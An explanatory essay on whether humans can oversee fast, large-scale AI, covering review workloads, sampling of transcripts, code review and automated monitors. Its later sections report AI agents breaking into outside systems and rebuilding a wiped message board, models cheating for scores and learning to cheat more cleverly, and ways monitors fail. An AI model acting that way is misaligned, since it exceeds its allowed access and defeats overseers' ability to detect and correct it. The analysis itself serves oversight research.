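Much higher speeds may be possible. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a test in which a Cerebras system ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. The essay lists ten ways to cut that time further, such as building the parameters into the chip's circuits, raising the clock rate, or inventing a programming language that needs fewer tokens. It suggests that together they might reduce it to about 10 milliseconds. That figure is a guess, and some of the methods would make the model somewhat worse, but none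 of them conflicts with known physics.

### What speed costs in throughput

On GPUs, an operator can make each copy faster by running fewer copies at once. When the example model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters runs on a server with eight H100s, the server reads 100 gigabytes of parameters once for all copies in each round of tokens, plus up to 1.35 gigabytes of cache for each copy. The eight chips together read 26.8 terabytes a second. The table gives the highest speeds this rate would allow, leaving out delays from arithmetic and from traffic between chips.

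| Copies on the server | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42 | about 17,000 |
| 40 | 174 | about 7,000 |
| 1 | 264 | 264 |

If a server runs one copy instead of 400, that copy runs about six times as fast, but the server's total output falls to about a sixtieth. Adding GPUs speeds up a single copy only up to a point. According to Cerebras, the chips have to synchronise their results after each layer, and beyond a certain number of chips, synchronising takes more time than the extra chips save.

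Wafers avoid much of this loss but need a lot of silicon. The example model's 100 gigabytes would fit in the memory of two H100s but would need three wafers, and each wafer has 4 trillion transistors, as many as 50 H100s combined. VentureBeat reports that one Cerebras installation for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, takes up about 20 racks. The installation can serve many users at once because each layer can work on a different user's token.

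Cerebras says that the CS-4 eases the tradeoff between speed for each user and total throughput. StorageReview reports that the company claims up to 30 times the performance of GPU systems and 10 times the throughput per watt of its own previous system. The first claim is based on a comparison with unnamed GPU systems on one model. The second is hard to reconcile with the report by Xie and colleagues that the CS-4 doubles both performance and power use, which would leave throughput per watt unchanged.

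Fast service is still scarce. Edwards describes the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 as "premium-priced", and OpenAI first offered Ultrafast only to a small group of customers and planned to widen access as capacity grew.

### From tokens to finished work

Tokens per second, even when measured accurately, is not enough to work out how soon a model finishes a task, because part of the time passes before the answer starts. VentureBeat reports that Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token reply, although at almost 1,000 tokens per second the writing takes only about half a second. The other five seconds must have gone into something else, such as reading the prompt or reasoning before the answer. Epoch AI found that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the wait for the first token grows more than proportionally with the length of the prompt.

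Models also differ in how many turns they take to complete the same task. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several on professional tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. If every turn took equally long, Astra would finish in less than half the time of the Claude models. But fewer turns do not always mean better thinking, and Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on this test.

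Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol with itself on both kinds of hardware, which removes differences between models. Ultrafast finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 6.9 times as fast. Both figures are well below 14, and they come from a company that sells the hardware. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, explains why a faster part speeds up the whole by less:

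overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, an overall speed-up of 5.6 means generation took about 88% of the original time. The other 12% went into work that did not get faster, such as running programs or searching files. Even with infinitely fast generation, the tasks would finish only about 8.7 times as fast.

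GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks allows a rough comparison with human speed. The model uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Writing them one after another would take between 31 minutes and 5 hours at the standard service's 54 tokens a second, and between 2 and 22 minutes at Ultrafast's 750. The standard service could thus be up to twice as fast as the person or as much as five times slower, while Ultrafast would be roughly 3 to 27 times as fast. These estimates combine one model's token use with a later model's speed, leave out the time that tools take, and cover only tasks that the model can finish.

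The comparison can also change with the time allowed. In the discussion of Erdil's essay, one participant argued that an ordinary PC in 1997 could have matched the best chess players if given far more time per move than they had. On that view, the PC could do the task, but more slowly than a person. Another participant doubted that extra time would have been enough, because the best players also used it better than the programs did.

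For work in the physical world, experiments often take longer than thinking. The hardware engineer gave the example of designing an engine. Suppose an AI does ten years of design work in a day, but the factory then needs a month to build the prototypes and another to test them. Ten such rounds take about 20 months, compared with at least 100 years for human designers. The project is about 60 times as fast, although the thinking is thousands of times as fast. Another commenter replied that a fast AI would write better simulations and need fewer prototypes. With three rounds instead of ten, the project would take six months and be about 200 times as fast. The engineer doubted that simulations could replace many experiments, because published data are often too incomplete to base simulations on.

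AI research has similar delays. OpenAI says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but that with Ultrafast they can sometimes get through several rounds in a working day. Its engineers also use Ultrafast during system failures. The model reads logs and helps prepare a fix, but the engineers still judge the fix and deploy it themselves. If the model's share of an hour-long repair fell from 30 minutes to two, and the engineers still needed their own 30, the repair would take 32 minutes.

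## How much AI output people can review

When an AI model prepares a fix and an engineer decides whether to deploy it, the engineer's workload depends on how many fixes arrive and how long each one takes to check. The cluster's FLOP/s don't appear in the calculation:

reviewers at any moment = items per hour × share that people check × hours per check

An item can be an answer, a change to a program, or an action such as sending a payment.

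The number of answers to review can stay flat while compute rises. Suppose the example cluster writes 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> tokens a second, as in the earlier estimate of running copies, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never reads. The cluster then gives 50,000 answers a second. If its owner buys ten times as many chips and lets the model reason ten times as long, that rate stays the same. It also stays the same if the owner instead uses the extra chips to run a model with ten times as many active parameters, or to write ten drafts of each answer and keep the best one. However, better answers to harder questions may take longer to follow.

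If engineers find a way to run the same model with a tenth of the arithmetic, the same chips may produce ten times as many answers for people to review.

### How fast people read and review

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second. The earlier count of copies used this speed.

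Checking takes longer than reading. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) studied programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. It found that code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less were effective, catching more than half of the defects. At about ten tokens a line, 200 lines an hour is 0.56 tokens a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of reading prose.

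*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The paper gives similar figures for other skilled activities.

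The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this leaves out the fast, unconscious control of movement, such as keeping one's balance. Their objection holds for the brain as a whole, but reviewing is slow, deliberate work of the kind Zheng and Meister measured. Counted the same way, reading at 240 words a minute comes to about 20 bits a second, so the two estimates of human capacity differ only by a factor of two. Approving or rejecting a change takes a single bit, so nearly all the reviewer's time goes into understanding the change.

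### Reviewers for the example cluster

If people had to read everything the example cluster writes, the number reading at any moment would be:

5 × 10<sup>7</sup> / 5.3 = about 9 million

A week has 168 hours, so it takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks to staff one position around the clock. The cluster would need about 40 million full-time readers. If the cluster wrote only code and people reviewed 200 lines an hour, it would need about 380 million full-time reviewers.

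Most of the tokens are reasoning, abandoned drafts and messages between programs, which few people would want to review, so we can count finished tasks instead. If the cluster used as many tokens per task as GPT-5 does on METR's software tasks, it would finish 180,000 to 1.8 million tasks every hour, each of which would take a person an hour. If checking each result takes six minutes, checking them all would take 18,000 to 180,000 reviewers at any moment, or a total staff of about 76,000 to 760,000 working 40-hour weeks.

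That is still a very large workforce, though at least 50 times smaller than the 40 million. But a reviewer who sees only the result can't tell whether the model did something harmful while producing it, such as copying private data or switching off a test.

People could also read a random sample of the full record. Reading one token in 10,000 would take about 4,000 full-time readers, roughly the staff of a large company.

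### What a random sample can catch

Reviewers have to read whole transcripts, the complete records of individual tasks, because single tokens taken at random would make no sense. Suppose each transcript has 100,000 tokens, which take a person just over five hours to read. The cluster produces about 43 million transcripts a day, and the 4,000 readers can read 4,320 of them.

The chance that the sample includes at least one bad transcript is:

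chance = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Here f is the share of transcripts that people read, one in 10,000, and k is the number of bad transcripts. The table assumes that bad transcripts occur at random and that readers recognise every one they see.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Number of bad transcripts | Chance of reading one within a day | Chance of reading one within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
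| 1 in 1,000 | 43,200 a day | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,320 a day | 35% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 432 a day | 4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 43 a day | 0.4% | 79% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 16 a year | less than 0.001% | 0.16% |

Sampling therefore works well for common faults. If a model invents a source in one task out of a thousand, the readers will probably see it on the first day and can estimate how often it happens. But they will almost certainly miss an event that happens only once, because their chance of reading that transcript is one in 10,000. They would have to read half of all transcripts to have an even chance of seeing it, which would take 20 million people.

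If none of the 4,320 sampled transcripts is bad, reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 4,320 transcripts overall are bad. Out of 43 million transcripts, that still allows for up to about 30,000 bad ones a day.

Readers also miss some of the bad transcripts they read. If they recognise only half, about as well as the reviewers did in Kemerer and Paulk's study, the clean sample is consistent with up to 60,000 bad transcripts a day. They may miss a plan that several copies of a model carry out in small steps, since each transcript can look harmless by itself. And if they read a transcript the next morning, they can only report a payment that the model has already made.

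Reviewers have a better chance of finding a bad transcript if they choose which ones to read. If only 1% of the tasks involve irreversible actions, the same 4,000 people could read one in 100 of those transcripts, which raises their chance of finding a single bad one in that group from 0.01% to 1%. At this scale software has to do most of the choosing, so the result depends on how well it picks out those transcripts.

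### Code review under a growing load

Programmers already review AI output every day. They usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product. These requests leave dated records, so researchers can measure how human review changes as AI writes more of the code.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of the requests as written by AI.

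| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

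The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so humans reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Much of the added human review was brief. People approved about half of all pull requests silently, meaning without writing anything, and this share stayed the same as the number of pull requests tripled. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably took less care over each request, although a careful reviewer may also approve silently after finding nothing to object to.

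The average active developer at the company wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median request grew from 35 to 61 lines. At 200 lines an hour, carefully reviewing every request once would have taken about 4 hours a month per developer in early 2025 and 14 hours in April 2026. The true figures are higher because a few very large requests, which barely affect the median, contain much of the code. Even so, the company probably had enough developer time for humans to review everything, if it had been willing to give up some of the gain in speed.

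Lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. AI-written requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than similar requests by the same authors, so the people who did review them were not just approving them without checking.

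These review figures come from one company, which set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. The figures are trends over time, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes the company made. Public projects show a similar pattern, with more variation.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It counted a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it. About 80% of requests without signs of AI use were reviewed, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The share for AI-assisted requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes from a small number of very productive people.

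"Fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, had a review rate below 30%. In early 2024, before they had agents, their rate was about 50%, which was already lower than that of other contributors. The effect of agents should therefore be measured from 50%, not 80%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review. Of them, 67.5% came from people who did not own the part of the code they were changing. Without AI, these outsiders waited longer for approval than core members did, but with AI they got approval faster and with less scrutiny. Review would be most useful for outsiders' changes because outsiders know the code least, though they may have submitted smaller or simpler changes.

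### Approving actions in advance

An agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, can also ask for permission before each action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can answer each request or let the agent go ahead without asking. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users choose automatic approval more often than new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may now be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. If so, the number of approvals is a poor measure of how closely they supervise.

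According to the same source, the time Claude Code works before stopping in its longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. At 50 tokens a second, an agent can write up to 135,000 tokens in 45 minutes, which would take seven hours to read. The agent actually writes less than this because it spends part of the time waiting for programs to run, but few users could read all of its output and still save time.

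### One engineer and a million lines

A software project from May 2026 shows how much AI work one person can oversee. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms.

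The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of about 730 a second. That is about 1/69,000 of the example cluster's output, but reading it as it appeared would still have taken 136 people working around the clock. The final change added about a million lines. At ten tokens a line, that is about 10 million tokens, or 1.5% of what the copies wrote.

Reviewing just those million lines at 200 an hour would take about 5,000 hours. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. Careful human review of every line would therefore have used up most of the time the AI saved.

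Sumner checked the work in other ways. Bun already had a set of tests that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. They made more than a million checks on some platforms, and he confirmed that they were really running. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read many of their findings to see whether they were catching real differences, and compared much of the old and new code himself.

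He also corrected the process instead of individual mistakes. At one point the copies were putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, so he changed the instructions and told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours. An instruction like this affects thousands of changes, so an hour spent on it can do far more than an hour spent reading code.

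The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the old code updated a list inside a safety check. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust leaves it out of the finished product, so the update never happened. The two lines look almost the same, and a human comparing them could easily have missed the difference too.

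The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The old program showed the correct behaviour in almost every case, and a new product would have no such reference. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The count of 19 regressions includes only those that someone has noticed.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic runs far more agents in its own research. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and agents made more than a billion decisions that month.

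This averages 1.3 million decisions an hour, or about 45 for each agent. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, Anthropic would need about 3,700 people working at any moment, which would take a staff of nearly 16,000 on 40-hour weeks. Ten seconds is enough to read about 40 words, so most approvals would provide little oversight.

Software does most of this checking and passes about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people, roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Even if each case took five hours, six or seven people could read all 50 that week. Employees also supervise the agents they use, but if they miss a problem, the reviewers can catch it only if the software selects it.

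A single incident can also produce more material than one investigator can read. METR (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files sent among roughly 1,200 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

Each person could have much more AI output to review in future. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI does most of the development work, humans still set its direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for the output of 1,000 workers. An employee who spent an entire 40-hour week reviewing would have 2.4 minutes for each worker's weekly output. That might be enough time to read a short summary and ask one question, but not to check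 whether the summary is true.

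## Does a large compute ratio make human oversight infeasible

People can read only a tiny share of the text a large cluster produces. Whether a ratio of 100,000 brains to one person makes oversight infeasible depends on what overseers have to achieve.

### What overseers must be able to do

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. His definition of "meaningful human control" is demanding: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

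The EU's AI Act sets more modest requirements. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the tasks that overseers must be able to carry out. The table matches these tasks with Aguirre's conditions and gives a rough judgement of what would make each task more work.

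| Condition in *Control Inversion* | Closest provision in Article 14 | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly | The variety of things the system does |
| Goal modification | None | The number of goals and the difficulty of changing them |
| Behavioural boundaries | Safeguards that the developer builds in where feasible | The number of ways the system can act on the world |
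| Decision override | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The number of decisions that matter |
| Emergency shutdown | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The number of places where it runs |

Article 14 also requires overseers to stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a task missing from Aguirre's list.

Nothing in the last column is measured in FLOP/s. Even where Article 14 requires a check of every item, the reviewers' work depends on the number of items. For example, if a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Police and border authorities can be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.) If users want to act on 1,000 matches a day and each of the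 two checks takes three minutes, the checks take 100 hours of work a day. A system that used ten times as much computation per face would need the same 100 hours.

Meeting Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not prove that people can control a superintelligence, because its oversight tasks apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" and were written for products with a defined purpose. The EU has also not tested the article in practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest.

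### The argument step by step

People seldom spell out the argument from compute ratios in full, but it needs something like these steps:

1. A cluster does N times as much computation as a person.
2. It therefore thinks N times as much, or N times as fast.
3. To oversee it, people must follow a fixed share of that thinking.
4. Neither more people nor help from machines can close the gap.
5. So human oversight fails.

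The claim about computation is the safest. In FLOP/s, the example cluster equals between 1,000 and 10 million brains. A critic can object that this estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. A defender can answer that even 1,000 brains are too many for one person to follow. The defender can add that the largest sites grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, so if the estimate were 100 times too high, the problem would arrive only about four years later.

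That answer is fair, but if every value of N from 1,000 to 10 million leads to the same conclusion, the size of N matters very little. The argument then needs another reason why oversight fails at 1,000 when a manager can oversee ten people.

More computation does not necessarily mean more thinking. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku did 400 times as much arithmetic as the middle estimate for a brain, but it did no thinking that people had to oversee. A cluster that runs language models does produce something like thinking, but adding chips mostly lets it run more copies of a model, not run each copy faster.

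A defender of the argument can repair this step by counting what the models write and do, without reference to brains. The example cluster could run 5 million copies of a model, whatever a brain's FLOP/s may be. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano warns that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. If he is right, there will be far more machine thinking than human thinking on any measure. But the worry then rests on the number, speed and ability of the agents, not on the ratio of FLOP/s.

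### Whether overseers must follow a fixed share

Reading 1% of the example cluster's output would require about 94,000 people to be reading at all times. Ten times the output would require ten times as many people, so if the share has to stay fixed, a large enough cluster will need more readers than any workforce has.

Reviewers do not have to read a fixed share of a cluster's transcripts to measure how often common faults occur. A random sample of 4,320 transcripts measures this about equally well whether the cluster produced 43 million transcripts or 43 billion. But a small sample will almost certainly miss a single disastrous act, so if reading is the only safeguard against rare disasters, the share read does have to stay fixed as output grows.

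People have other safeguards, though. They can set the goals, approve the few actions that could do great harm, make spot checks and stop the system. The newsletter Understanding AI compares this to a driverless Waymo, which makes its own second-to-second decisions, and predicts that military AI will similarly make tactical decisions while generals choose which part of the battlefield to enter and what kinds of targets to attack. One reader objected that this assumes a limit to AI's intelligence, and asked why people should keep making the strategic decisions once AI makes them better.

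People can keep the right to decide even when someone else would decide better, as clients do with their lawyers. But that right is less useful to a client who can't tell good advice from bad, and a general who always accepts an AI's plans has given up control, even if he keeps the formal authority to reject them.

A result from control theory, Ashby's law of requisite variety, seems at first to support the idea that overseers have to keep pace with the machine:

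number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of available responses

If 1,000 things can go wrong and a controller has only ten responses, the controller can at best narrow the outcomes to 100. A cluster can act in far more ways than a person can respond, so the person would seem to have little hope of controlling it.

But the law assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A working power switch breaks this assumption because it turns the machine off no matter what the machine was doing. Similarly, a bank that caps an agent's payments at 1,000 euros doesn't need to foresee every reason the agent might try to send more. The law is a real obstacle to fine control, such as steering millions of agents towards good results. Keeping them from a few known kinds of harm takes far fewer responses, provided that the switch and the limits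 hold.

### The chief executive at a fiftieth of the speed

Aguirre responds to the idea of overseeing AI from above with an analogy. A human chief executive leads a fast-growing company whose staff think and work 50 times faster than the executive. A one-hour meeting takes up 50 hours of the staff's time. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten working weeks.

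In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the employees mean well but can't wait weeks for each answer, so they find bureaucratic ways around the executive until the company runs itself. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

Aguirre's analogy of an executive overseeing a faster staff needs a speed ratio of only 50, far below the usual ratios of cluster compute to brain compute. OpenAI's Ultrafast service already writes up to 75 times as fast as the 10 tokens a second that Davidson assumes for a person, although it speeds up finished work much less. Pointing out that transistor counts are meaningless therefore doesn't refute Aguirre's argument. Aguirre attributes the executive's loss of control to a combination of speed, limited information and diverging goals. The staff decide what goes into the reports, and they benefit from not waiting for the executive.

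Boards of directors are evidence that human oversight can be feasible despite a large compute ratio. Suppose ten directors each spend eight full days a year on a company with 100,000 employees. The directors work 640 hours in total and the employees work about 200 million, which is more than 300,000 hours for each hour the board works. The directors still approve the budget and can dismiss the chief executive.

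However, boards have a lot of help. Managers supervise the staff, auditors check the accounts, and courts punish fraud. Employees also have separate lives and consciences, so someone in a large conspiracy might expose it. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, share the same parameters, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Boards oversee companies despite a huge ratio of labour, so such a ratio does not by itself defeat oversight. But directors are about as clever as the people they supervise, so boards are little guide to overseeing something much more capable than its overseers.

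Auditors are a more useful comparison because they also rely on sampling. They don't follow every payment, but they can ask for any document and can refuse to approve the accounts, which frightens lenders and investors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds no equivalent in AI. Companies build the systems and decide when to release them, while independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The paper defines control as being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, with someone answerable for failing to do so. By that definition, Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent promises to let outside evaluators work inside the companies help with detection but don't give those evaluators the power to stop anything.

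In another of Aguirre's analogies, a newly created AI is completely loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. The AI has to make nearly all the judgement calls itself, so it is doubtful whether the fern is in control, even though the AI is loyal.

*Control Inversion* treats alignment, which roughly means that an AI system wants what its makers want, as separate from control. Aguirre argues that human control of even a perfectly aligned system would be impossible or meaningless if the system's thinking were fast, complex and deep enough.

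*What Success Might Look Like* describes a happier scenario. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence, SuperMind, does work she can't understand. A copy of SuperMind called Bob acts as her assistant, answering her questions and carrying out her plans. Alice is far better off than the fern because she can ask as many questions as she likes. But if SuperMind is deceiving her, Bob probably is too, because he is a copy of it. She would be safer with a second assistant that another company had trained by different methods, though she could still choose only among the options her assistants managed to explain.

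### Whether checking is easier than doing

Overseers can also keep up with a faster worker if checking a result takes much less effort than producing it, as it does for some tasks. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. When a number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors can be beyond any computer, while checking them still takes an instant. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are similar, because a simple program can check every step.

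Many tasks have no such shortcut. Carefully reviewing every line of Sumner's rewrite of Bun would have taken almost as long as doing the rewrite by hand.

Understanding AI points out that people often give better feedback once they see a concrete proposal. A chief executive looking at plans for a new factory may notice something she forgot to ask for. Seeing a proposal helps when the designer is honest and the mistake is visible, but it helps much less when the designer hides a weakness, because the reviewer must rule out every possible weakness while the designer needs only one.

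Computer science also limits oversight, because no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do some particular harmful thing. Overseers can avoid this problem by refusing to run programs they can't check, as engineers sometimes do in aviation and other fields where failure has serious consequences. Aguirre accepts that people might in theory control a superintelligence this way. They would have to build it from formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, and expand its abilities gradually. He thinks AI developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to do this.

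### Machines that monitor machines

Reading everything the example cluster writes would take about 40 million full-time staff, so people can't do it without help from machines. Automated monitoring uses a program, usually another AI model, to read each transcript and score how suspicious it looks, often while the agent is still working. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program blocks the action or passes the case to a person.

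Using AI models to monitor other models scales well. A monitor with a tenth of the parameters of the model it watches needs about a tenth of the arithmetic to read every token once, and a company that doubles its chips can double its monitors as well.

The number of cases that reach people is harder to keep down:

cases for people = bad transcripts × detection rate + harmless transcripts × false alarm rate

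The example cluster produces about 43 million transcripts a day. Suppose one in a million is bad and the monitor detects 90% of those.

| False alarm rate | Real cases a day | False alarms a day | Reviewers at six minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39 | 43,200 | about 540 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 4,320 | about 54 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39 | 432 | about 6 |

In the first row, reviewers would see about 1,100 false alarms for every real case and might soon stop taking them seriously. In the last row, six people working eight-hour shifts could cover the whole cluster. If the cluster grew tenfold, there would be about 390 real cases a day, so the company would need about ten reviewers even if the false alarm rate were a tenth as high. In all three rows, the monitor misses about four bad transcripts a day.

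A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad transcripts and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad transcripts get past both. If the monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 10%.

Developers therefore have to measure how reliable a monitor is. They can plant bad transcripts among ordinary ones and count how many it flags. If it flags all 300 of 300 planted transcripts, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of transcripts of that kind. The test does not cover tricks that nobody thought to include, and it is less reassuring if the monitored model can tell it is being tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems understand and can plan around them.

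Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which is useful only if that reasoning reflects what the model will do. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct of September 2026 forbids its models to hide their reasoning from human auditors, but the rule does not guarantee that they will comply. According to Christiano and Wiblin, training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Training against a monitor's alarms could similarly produce a model that behaves just as badly but sets off fewer of them.

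Recent incidents offer mixed evidence on whether human oversight is feasible. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A person spending six minutes on each transcript would have needed about seven years of full-time work. If all four cases were among those transcripts, a random sample of one in 10,000 would have had a 0.04% chance of including any of them. But Anthropic ran the scan only after OpenAI's disclosure, too late to prevent the intrusions.

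OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Reading faster might not have helped, because the engineers had already seen a warning sign. OpenAI later wiped the message board that the agents had set up, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use AI monitoring to stay in control, and well-behaved AI systems to stay ahead of badly behaved ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that this amounts to improving today's techniques bit by bit and hoping for the best. The plan would also need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Both expect people to lose control on the present path. They disagree about whether monitors can improve as fast as the systems they watch,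 and neither view depends on how many brains a cluster equals.

### Slowing the machine down

A large compute ratio does not by itself make human oversight infeasible, because the machine's owner can change its speed. Suppose a company's AI agents submit 1,000 program changes a day and its staff can check 400. After 30 days, 18,000 unchecked changes have piled up. The company can hire more reviewers, let changes through unchecked or limit the agents to 400 a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard building faster than anyone can check as a choice, and they want AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long they take to check it.

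Speed does matter in an emergency. If a person needs ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the example cluster generates 30 billion tokens in that time, and a single agent on the Ultrafast service could generate 450,000. A human decision to stop would often come too late, so the first stop has to be automatic. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move past a preset level, which gives people time to think. For AI agents, software could freeze payments or network access at a set limit, and a person would decide whether to lift the freeze.

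Some human checks slow a machine down by taking time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that real-world experiments and compulsory approvals limit even a superintelligent system, and that approvals take up a larger share of a fast system's total time because it has fewer other delays. If a project needs 100 days of work and ten days of waiting for approvals, an AI that does the work 100 times as fast still needs 11 days to finish it, ten of them spent waiting.

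The owner may want to abolish the approvals, especially on the fast project. Without them, the slow project would have finished 9% sooner and the fast one 91% sooner. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happened across the whole economy, he argues, humans would lose control of commerce without anyone having seized it.

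AI companies already face this pressure. In September 2026, the heads of several of the largest said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only its own work, and one that pauses alone may lose its place without making anyone safer. The companies have also made huge spending commitments. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Governments have the same difficulty with one another.

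Competition between rivals is a serious objection to relying on a pause, but it would be just as serious if the machines ran at human speed. Rivals have sometimes agreed to restraints, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

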